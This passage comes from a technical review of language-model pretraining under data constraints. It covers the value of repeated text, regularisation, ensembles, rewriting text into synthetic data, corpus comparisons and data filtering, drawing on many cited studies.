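| Chai and Xiong, 20 training tokens per parameter | 4 to 5 |
| Chai and Xiong, 300 training tokens per parameter | 10 to 12 |

### Why the studies disagree

Chai and Xiong find that repeated text retains more of its value at high ratios of tokens to parameters, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* finds the opposite. One paper counts all training tokens and the other counts only unique ones, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two ratios rise together for a given number of epochs.

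Chai and Xiong suggest that the method is partly responsible. The other team estimated the value of repeats with a fitted formula, and small errors in the formula become large errors in the estimate. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of 0.002 bits per byte can move the estimated value of a repeated token anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12. When Chai and Xiong applied the fitted-formula method to their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared. The effective-data formula also can't represent a repeated run that does worse than a single pass over the same text, which happened in 21 of the 80 cases where they could check.

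Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, whereas the other team tuned it and went as high as 1.6. Without weight decay, the runs with the least text per parameter overfit badly, which may be why repeats look so poor at low ratios. Better regularisation might flatten the trend or even reverse it. For small numbers of epochs, the measured values are more reliable than the fitted formula, whose typical error is about 3.5% of the loss. That is seven times the 0.5% difference between four epochs and fresh text in the 2023 comparison.

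The effect of model size is easier to sort out, because it depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Chai and Xiong tried three designs:

| Held fixed | Model sizes | Result on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs fell from 15 to 4 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stayed near 4 |
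| 20 training tokens per parameter, half from a subset seen eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Loss added by repetition fell by a third |

They explain all three results with one quantity, z = (R − 1)N/U, which also appears in the overfitting penalty. Compared with fresh text, repetition adds about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte to the loss. A larger model raises z, and therefore the added loss, if the dataset stays the same, but z hardly changes if the dataset grows with the model. Xue and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so their larger models did worse. Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of about 0.6 and add only 0.01 bits per byte, consistent with the 2023 finding.

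This account does not explain every result. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that the value of repeats falls with model size even when unique tokens per parameter stay constant. Its measure of that value, k, drops to a fifth between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong, however, saw almost no change in the best number of epochs on web text and a small decline on code. The best number of epochs is not the same quantity as k, but the two should move in roughly the same direction.

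The first design is the relevant one for a developer with a frozen dataset. Each new model would be larger than the last but would train on the same text, so it could make fewer useful passes over it.

### Paraphrasing instead of repeating

A developer can also have a model reword old text, so that each pass shows familiar content in a new form. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested this with a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, which rewrote each document up to 16 times in styles such as questions, tables and FAQs.

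Paraphrasing helped small models most. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, it worked better than plain repetition for models with up to about 50 million parameters and worse for models with more than about 190 million. A 600-million-parameter model did better with repetition once it had more than about 8 unique tokens per parameter. Extrapolating from these results suggests that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

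That forecast is hard to reconcile with the training of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that used a large amount of rewritten web text. Its developers may have been wrong to use so much, but they also had access to better methods than the experiment tested. A stronger rewriting model or a wider range of styles could give very different results, so the experiment is better evidence about one low-compute way of paraphrasing than about paraphrasing in general.

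The comparison favored paraphrasing because the compute figures exclude the compute used to rewrite the text, and because the rewriting model had been trained on text outside the dataset.

Developers can also add a different kind of text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, mixing Python code into a limited supply of English text doubled the effective number of tokens, even though the tests covered only natural language. This would help only developers who had unused code.

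### Repeating some text more than the rest

Developers often repeat the sources they consider best more than the rest, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Datasets also contain duplicates that filters miss. How much repetition hurts performance depends on which text is repeated and how often.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) updated the 2022 experiment for models trained near the compute-optimal ratio. Again, 10% of the training tokens came from a small pool of repeated documents. Loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was typically about 3% higher than in a run without repetition. The worst case was about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million.

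A 3% rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. In the worst case, the 344-million-parameter model only matched a run on fresh text that used 67% as much compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67. Only a tenth of its training tokens were repeats, so leaving them out and stopping early would have produced a better model. The worst-case waste grew with model size, from 19% of compute for the smallest model to 33% for the largest. These percentages are rough because they come from a curve with three constants fitted to only six runs.

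Milder repetition raises the loss much less. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, half of the training tokens came from a subset of the data. Training on that subset twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte, and training on it eight times raised it by 0.02 to 0.03. Spreading the repeats over more text helped slightly. Order had a far larger effect. Showing the model the same block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

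*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that developers can safely repeat a scarce source substantially more times when they mix it with general text than when they train on it alone. The best number of repeats still falls as the model grows. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, combined a scarce corpus of 100 million tokens with general web text in a ratio of four to one. With text derived from Wikipedia, 48 passes worked best for a 35-million-parameter model and 24 for an 80-million-parameter model. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a 520-million-parameter model did better with 8 passes than with 4 or 16. Its loss was about 0.5 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, with half as much training.

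Evidence conflicts on which kinds of text tolerate the most repetition. Chai and Xiong trained separate models on seven sources and found that repetition began to raise the loss sooner on predictable text. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) mixed code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text into general data, and found that domains with a lower final loss (more predictable text) did best with more repeats. That study kept total training tokens fixed, so more repeats also gave the domain a larger share of the training run, which may explain the benefit.

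### Applying the results to much larger models

These experiments give direct evidence of cause and effect wherever two runs differ only in how much of the text is new.

The main weakness is that almost all models in the 2026 studies had 2 billion parameters or fewer. Lovelace and colleagues trained a few larger ones, up to 5 billion, to check their formula. Llama 3.1-405B is about 200 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter model. To show roughly how much this matters, the table gives the added loss that each formula predicts if a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B for four epochs on 4 trillion tokens, instead of for one epoch on 16 trillion.

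| Formula | Added loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Effective data with k of 15 | 0.001 |
| Overfitting penalty with one constant | 0.007 |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 0.015 |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.016 |
| Overfitting penalty with four constants | 0.14 |

The first and third rows use the corrected DeepMind constants for the data term, and the fourth assumes 4 bytes per token. Four of the five predictions are smaller than the 0.026-nat gap between Gopher and Chinchilla calculated with the same DeepMind constants. The two studies that differ on tokens per parameter have almost equal predictions.

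The last prediction, a penalty of 0.14 nats, is far larger than the others. It would make four epochs much worse than one, because by the DeepMind constants, going from 4 trillion to 16 trillion fresh tokens would lower the loss by only 0.02 nats. Yet the formula behind it fits the small models in its own study best, and it comes from the same runs as the version that predicts 0.007. Small experiments can't show which version is right for a model hundreds of times larger. The largest direct test of four epochs is still the 2023 run with 8.7 billion parameters, and its result supports the smaller estimates.

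In mixture-of-experts models, the penalty for repetition could depend on total parameters or only on active ones. Xue and colleagues compared a dense model with 784 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 701 million, which used 0.39 times as much compute. The two overfit at almost the same rate, which suggests that the penalty depends on total parameters. If so, by Chai and Xiong's formula, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro for four epochs on a quarter of its 33 trillion training tokens would have added about 0.011 bits per byte to its loss. If the penalty depends only on active parameters, the increase would have been 0.0003 bits per byte.

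## Experiments that fix the text and let compute grow

Most of the experiments on repeated text used an ordinary training recipe and varied the number of passes. Kim and colleagues also changed the recipe. With 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, they looked for the method that gave the lowest loss on held-out pages from the same source.

### From one overfitted model to many

The experiments started with the standard recipe of repeating the data and making the model larger. Both steps eventually stopped helping. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75 nats per token.

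The next step was stronger regularisation, which is anything that discourages a model from memorising its training text. One form of it is weight decay, which developers usually set to about 0.1. The team tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best value was 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest models. Larger models now always did better, and their losses followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

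L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and the limit of 3.43, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 of that limit. The team compares recipes by their limits because, with unlimited compute, a recipe that starts badly but levels off at a lower loss is the better choice.

Ensembles level off at a lower loss than single models. The team trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, each with its own random starting parameters and data order, and averaged their predictions. As the number of models grows, the loss approaches 3.34. Three models together get below 3.43, the limit the curve predicts for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a passage often contains several clues to the next token, and separately trained models learn to use different ones.

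Ensembles did better when each member overfit somewhat, with about twice the epochs and half the weight decay that were best for a single model, perhaps because the members then differed more from one another. This lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Making the members larger as well as more numerous gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

| Recipe, 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
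|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model | 3.75 | 1x |
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29x |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (limit) | about 3x |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 (limit) | about 3.7x |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17x |

The two approximate multiples come from applying the team's fitted data curve to the published losses.

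### The baseline for the fivefold saving

In the main result, the last recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe at its best, which already repeats its text. The team tuned the standard recipe's learning rate, model size and number of epochs at four dataset sizes from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens. The 5.17 figure is therefore the advantage over repeating data without strong regularisation or ensembles. The advantage over a single pass would be larger.

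No one has trained a model that reaches 3.17. The figure comes from fitting curves to ensembles of up to five models, then fitting another curve to the limits of those curves. The best ensemble the team trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a saving of 3.75x. Changing the random seed moved the estimated limit for a single model by up to 0.02 nats. An error of that size in the joint limit would change the estimated saving of 5.17x by about 7%.

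Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token, but distillation avoids most of this. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the best single model trained in the ordinary way had 3.57, so the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a student of the same size that outperformed it. All the teachers had learned only from the 200 million tokens, so a developer with a frozen dataset can generate this kind of synthetic text.

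The improvements carried over to benchmarks, which the team ran only after choosing its recipes. The best ensemble beat the best model without strong regularisation by more than 9% on average across three tests of science and common sense.

The team also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. But the 73-billion-token run used another group's original settings. Better settings might have raised its score too, since smaller batches and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

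### More regularisation and smaller batches

Xu and colleagues added another form of regularisation to strong weight decay. Their models predict each next token twice, once from the ordinary text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. With 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and that of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. The team estimates that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires an extra pass through the model for every batch.

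Their runs exposed a problem with the usual loss formula. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, larger models gained more. Xu and colleagues therefore put both terms inside one bracket:

L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

In the new formula, loss depends mostly on whichever resource is scarcer, and ρ sets how strongly. When the team fitted both formulas to datasets of up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the additive one. If the pattern holds at larger scales, estimates that use the additive formula will understate how much a fixed dataset limits the largest models.

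Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates, matters about as much as weight decay. Developers usually make it large to keep many chips busy. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, an October 2026 study with 1 billion unique tokens, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised its best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Smaller batches make each update noisier, and the noise seems to reduce memorisation.

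Further changes brought the loss down to 2.946 after 32 epochs. The most useful were cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the embeddings as well. With small batches, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough, compared with the 3.2 that Kim and colleagues needed for a model of similar size on less text. The forms of regularisation partly replace one another, so multiplying the savings from each study does not give the total saving.

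### The slowrun contest

The research group Q Labs (2026) turned the problem into a public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The unlimited track has few restrictions, with an initial ceiling of 64 Nvidia H100 chips for seven days. Selected records show how quickly the cost rose:

| Date in 2026 | Method | Loss | Chip-hours |
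|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7-billion-parameter model | 3.402 | 6 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | about 700 |
| 23 April | Larger ensemble, several design changes | 3.001 | about 2,200 |

In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens.

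Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the highest published figure, 12.9x, in *q0*. They build ensembles with less compute by collecting many models from each training run. Every two epochs, they lower the learning rate until the model settles, save a copy, and raise the rate again so that the model moves away from the saved copy. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns to imitate the previous copy's predictions. At the end, they briefly fit each copy's weight in the average on held-out text.

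The baseline was eight separately trained models, trained for 256 epochs in total, with a loss of 3.048. The new method reached that loss after about 56 epochs and fell to 3.003 after 256. A larger version with 960 epochs reached 2.987, which is the source of the 12.9x figure. The method takes a lot of compute to run, since the best 256-epoch result averages 128 copies of the model. With only eight copies, it still matched the baseline after about 67 epochs.

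The 12.9x is measured against nanochat, a simple public training program, rather than a carefully tuned recipe for repeated data, so it is not comparable with the 5.17x that Kim and colleagues estimate. In the runs by Mandal and colleagues, one pass gave a loss of 3.802 and four passes gave 3.365, so more than half of the fall to 2.987 came with the first three repeats. The contest also rewards better model designs. Two sets of design changes lowered the eight-model record from 3.264 to 3.185, and they would probably also help developers who have plenty of text.

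### Diffusion models and artificial data

Some researchers have proposed changing what the model learns to predict. A diffusion language model fills in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so it has different tokens to predict each time it sees the same text. In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues reported that such models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 100 million tokens and 257 million parameters, then repeated the test with strong weight decay.

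| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The small gap in the second row suggests that most of diffusion's reported advantage came from comparing it with a poorly regularised model. The gap does not show that diffusion is worse, because the diffusion losses are upper bounds.

Pre-pretraining has a similar weakness. The model first trains on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or the changing states of a simulated grid, in the hope that it then learns language from less text. A program can generate these sequences without human writing, which would make them ideal for a frozen dataset. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4% in perplexity (a measure derived from loss), but the gain disappeared when they chose better starting values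 for the parameters.

At equal compute, artificial data never lowered the loss on natural text more than natural text did, even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available. However, the compute budget in that test allowed only about three passes over the natural text, and early repeats are almost as good as new text. Artificial data might compare better with a thirtieth pass. When Stern and colleagues added artificial data on top of the ordinary training, it helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens of natural text, but no longer helped with 1 billion.

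### Rewriting the text

Having a model rewrite web pages, an approach Maini and colleagues helped establish in 2024, has produced larger gains. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used the same 200 million tokens as the study of unlimited compute. A model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, producing about 3.7 billion tokens of new text. This lowered the loss of a well-regularised 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, a 1.48x gain in data efficiency. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the gain to 1.64x, and inserting written explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80x. These gains add to those from strong weight decay, and the team found that they also combine with those from ensembles.

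However, the rewriting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained on about 75,000 times as many tokens as the experiment allowed. A developer with only 200 million tokens could not have made it. The team expects that a rewriter trained on the same data as the student would also work, given enough data and compute, but did not train one because models at this scale can't reliably follow instructions.

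Yu and Xiong (2026) ran a larger test in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, training models with up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal number of tokens. Rewriter models reworded documents or turned them into questions, explanations and comparisons. Reinforcement learning rewarded the rewriters for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that would help the student model at its current stage. The table shows how much unique text, used once, would give the same average score on nine benchmarks.

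| Student | Human-written tokens | Repetition equals | Rewriting equals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2x |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7x |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4x |

At the largest size, the student trained on rewritten text averaged 58.6%, compared with 54.5% for a model trained on repeated text and 57.8% for one trained on the same number of tokens without repeats. The student beat the model trained on fresh text on six tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, and lost on three, including two that ask for a plausible continuation or solution. Text in a question-and-answer format may be particularly well suited to the six tests it won. The results still count against the forecast, based on experiments with a simpler method,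 that paraphrasing would lose its advantage over repetition in much smaller models.

Outside knowledge is also a problem here, because Yu and Xiong started their rewriters from an existing 1-billion-parameter model and used a faithfulness checker based on a small Qwen3 model. They reduced the risk that the rewriters would add facts. After reinforcement learning, the checker classified 96% of the reformatted texts as faithful to their source, up from 35% before. Removing the reward for faithfulness also made the student model worse, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from added facts. But the rewriters' ability to understand and rephrase a document still came from other text, so the experiment is better evidence of what developers can do with today's models than of what would happen if all datasets had stopped growing.

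### From millions of tokens to trillions

The main reason to expect these savings at larger scales is that, in the curves Kim and colleagues fitted, loss falls at almost the same rate for all three recipes as the dataset grows. The joint recipe also saves more than 5x at every size they tested. If this pattern continued, the saving would be the same with trillions of tokens. But the tests cover only an eightfold range of dataset sizes, and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

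Curves that fit small datasets well can give very different predictions when extrapolated to much larger ones. For single models of unlimited size, the fit by Kim and colleagues implies that going from 200 million to 10 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 40%. The fit by Xu and colleagues implies a drop of about two-thirds, to a level that looks implausibly low. Some gains in data efficiency also shrink within the tested range. The benefit of artificial data vanished between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and the data-efficiency multiple from rewriting fell as the models and datasets grew.

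Although the experiments are small, some had a ratio of parameters to unique tokens similar to that of a large model trained on the frozen dataset. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, trained for 31 epochs on GPT-3's half a trillion tokens, would have 0.8 parameters per unique token. With the recipe tuned for repetition, the October study found that the best number of epochs was 80 at about 0.5 parameters per token and 32 at 1.5. So 31 epochs might not be too many if the ratio matters more than the absolute size of the model, but the studies of repetition disagree on whether it does.

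The compute requirements are high. If each of the five models in the best ensemble by Kim and colleagues made 16 passes over the text, as their rule for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With unlimited text, that would have been enough to train a compute-optimal model with about 1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The ensemble only did as well as the standard recipe with 750 million tokens. Changing the recipe recovered just a small part of what the same compute could have achieved with new text.

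Scaling that ensemble up in proportion to GPT-3's dataset would require five models with 3.5 trillion parameters each, and about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 20 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, so no developer could have trained it in 2024. Growth in frontier compute may have made it feasible by 2026.

Time could be a tighter limit than compute, because small batches require many updates one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* extrapolates to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens. The near-optimal run would take 214 epochs and 22.6 years on about 6,100 H100 chips. These numbers are only illustrative, since they lie thousands of times beyond the study's data. The run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a leading company might be able to afford, but few would wait two decades for it to finish. Splitting the model across eight times as many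 chips would shorten the run to about six years. Larger batches would shorten it further but would raise the final loss.

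## Experiments that swap one training corpus for another

Pretraining datasets in 2025 were larger and more carefully chosen than those in 2019. Researchers can partly separate the effects of these two changes by training models on an old corpus and a new one, using the same compute for each.

### The recipe-by-corpus grid

Patel and Han (2026) ran the broadest public experiment of this kind and reported it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, published it on his site on 8 September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public corpus and an openly published training recipe (the model's design, optimizer, starting values and learning rate schedule). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is Ultra-FineWeb,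 which draws on much wider crawls and uses more sophisticated filtering.

They paired each recipe with each corpus and trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using several random seeds to reduce noise. Because the training text differed, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES rather than by loss. OLMES is a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

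| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Newer recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |

On a logarithmic scale, the newer corpora account for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The improvements from recipes and corpora hardly depend on each other. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores.

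Patel and Han put the joint rate at 1.57x a year, less than the 1.9x expected if the separate rates multiplied. Noise or some overlap between the gains could explain the difference. Both numbers are well below the several-fold annual rate that Epoch AI infers from released models.

The essay also warns against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. Much of that work made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or saving memory, and it helps little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore applies to small models, and the recipes' share could be considerably larger for frontier models.

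### How many tokens the runs used

Patel and Han report compute, not tokens, but we can estimate the token counts from the usual formula they use, C = 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, and D is the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so C is 120N². For 10¹⁹ FLOP, N is about 290 million and D about 5.8 billion. The table extends the calculation to budgets far beyond those in the experiment.

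| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ (smallest budget) | 29 million | 0.6 billion | 0.06 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160 million | 3.2 billion | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁹ (largest budget) | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 0.6 |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 6 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 560 billion | 11 trillion | 1,250 |

Even the largest compute-optimal run would end before completing one pass through OpenWebText, the smallest corpus. It would start repeating text only above about 49 tokens per parameter. A run on a newer corpus with the same model size and compute processes the same number of tokens, so the newer corpus's extra size gives no direct advantage. The 12.0x gain therefore mostly reflects better text and better selection.

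This limits what we can learn from the grid about growth in token counts. A developer with the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B but only OpenWebText as data would have needed more than a thousand passes over it, and the model would have been far worse from having too little text. The gain from switching to a 2025 corpus would be much larger than 12x, and possibly infinite. But most of that extra gain would come from the quantity of text, which hardly affects the result at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

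### Small models, easy tests and a shared crawl

Patel and Han suspect that the gain from quality shrinks in larger models, because a large model can absorb poor text and still learn from the rest, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Running out of text would instead increase the gain, so 12.0x is not a reliable estimate for a frontier run, or even a reliable lower or upper limit.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a note on tests by the research institute Ai2, reports that the OLMES tasks seem much less sensitive to a change of data mix than another common set. That would make differences between corpora harder to detect, but it would not necessarily lower the compute-equivalent gain, because extra compute may also change the OLMES scores less. The grid also provides little evidence about long programming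 tasks or difficult mathematics, because models this small could not do them with any corpus.

Most of the public corpora after 2019 come from Common Crawl, so the grid mainly compares ways of selecting text from one archive. It includes no licensed or private text, and no synthetic text of the kind that now makes up a large share of some training sets. The archive also grew over those years, so the gain from selection includes some effect of newer writing. However, Longpre and colleagues found that a corpus loses only a little value with each year of age.

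Newer crawls might also contain more copies of the test questions, which would inflate scores. One experiment suggests this effect is small. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, removing text that overlapped with the tests lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 62.3%.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

Researchers can isolate the effect of data selection by giving everyone the same raw text and varying only the filter. DataComp-LM, a 2024 testbed, did this with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. Participants chose which text to keep and trained standard models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, so a better score had to come from better data.

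The organisers' own selection, DCLM-Baseline, became a widely used reference. Simple rules first remove pages that are not in English, are repetitive or lack ordinary English words. A small, fast classifier then scores the remaining pages. Its training examples of good text were popular Reddit explanations and a set of written instructions and answers. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a small random sample survives each filter.

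| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28% |
| No highly repetitive pages | 45% |
| At least two common English words | 50% |
| These and similar rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| Rules, removal of duplicates and classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

On the full pool, the rules leave about 24 trillion tokens and the whole procedure leaves 3.8 trillion.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) improved on this selection by ranking each web page on its similarity to the closest practice question from a set of benchmarks and keeping the top tenth. Across more than 500 training runs, reaching the same performance took 4.7 times as much compute with text filtered only by rules, and 1.8 times as much with DCLM-Baseline. The ratio of the two implies that the DCLM-Baseline classifier itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6.

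Results on individual tests differ widely from the average. On a second pool, which included some synthetic text, the gain over no further filtering was 10.4x for ARC-Easy (school science), 5.2x for MMLU and 1.8x for Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Selection seems to help most when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents that a filter can find. A corpus comparison based mainly on science questions would therefore attribute much more of the improvement to data than one based on general language understanding.

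Some of the gain is also specific to the chosen tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text selected for ten benchmarks averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other tests, it scored lower than DCLM-Baseline, 44.2% against 46.3%. A model trained on text selected for those 39 tests instead led DCLM-Baseline by only 0.2 points on the original ten.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found a similar effect in ordinary quality classifiers. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections, using several collections as examples of good text. As the selections got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the good examples. Some did worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

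The reason lies in what the classifier measures. If p_good(x) is the probability of a document among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl, an ideal classifier gives it a score of

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

The filter can score a document highly because it is typical of the good examples or because it is rare in the crawl. It therefore favours the good examples that least resemble ordinary web text, and these also happen to resemble the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and that selecting a tiny "golden" subset is a poor goal.

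These results make the 12.0x gain harder to interpret. Corpus developers choose filters by training models and comparing their benchmark scores, so newer corpora have been tuned more times towards tests like those in OLMES. At least part of the measured gain probably comes from this tuning and would not carry over to every other task.

### Trading quantity for quality

Strict filtering of training data requires a large pool of tokens to select from. To train for a single pass over 15 trillion tokens, a developer who keeps only the best tenth of the pool needs 150 trillion tokens to start with. With a pool of 30 trillion, the developer would have to keep half. A larger crawl therefore lets the developer be more selective, even if the final dataset stays the same size.

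Suppose a developer had only 24 trillion raw tokens, a tenth of the DataComp-LM pool. The rules would leave about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the strict selection about 0.38 trillion. Training on 3.8 trillion tokens would then take 1.6 passes over the text left by the rules, or ten passes over the strict selection.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested nearly the same choice. They compared ten passes over text from DCLM-Baseline with one pass over text from RefinedWeb, a superset about ten times as large. Ten passes over the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline gave better results at several compute budgets, provided they raised the weight decay. The next table shows normalised average scores over 22 tasks for their largest models, which had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens.

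| Passes over strictly filtered text | Usual weight decay | Double weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Cutting the unique text to a tenth lowered the best score from 0.550 to 0.523. The score after ten passes was still higher than with fresh RefinedWeb text, so removing the classifier would have lowered the score more than removing nine-tenths of the filtered text. This is the most direct evidence here that better selection can outweigh a tenfold increase in quantity. It comes from training runs of about 2 × 10²² FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, a small fraction of the compute used to train current leading models.

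*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern for German, where good text is scarcer. Models trained repeatedly on a small, information-dense selection stayed ahead of models trained on randomly chosen text without repetition. Extending training on the dense selection from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score by 2.08 points, more than twice the gain for a 350-million-parameter model.

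Fang and colleagues also varied how often each document appears. When they chose 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, using a single copy of each of the best documents worked best. When the pool held only 280 billion tokens, including several copies of the best documents and fewer of the others worked better. A large pool therefore lets a developer train on high-quality documents without repeating them.

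Strict filtering can lose its advantage when there are too few unique tokens for the size of the model. In that case, repeating DCLM-Baseline did worse than a single pass over the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over loosely filtered data would work better than many passes over strictly filtered data.

### Why the best filter loosens as compute grows

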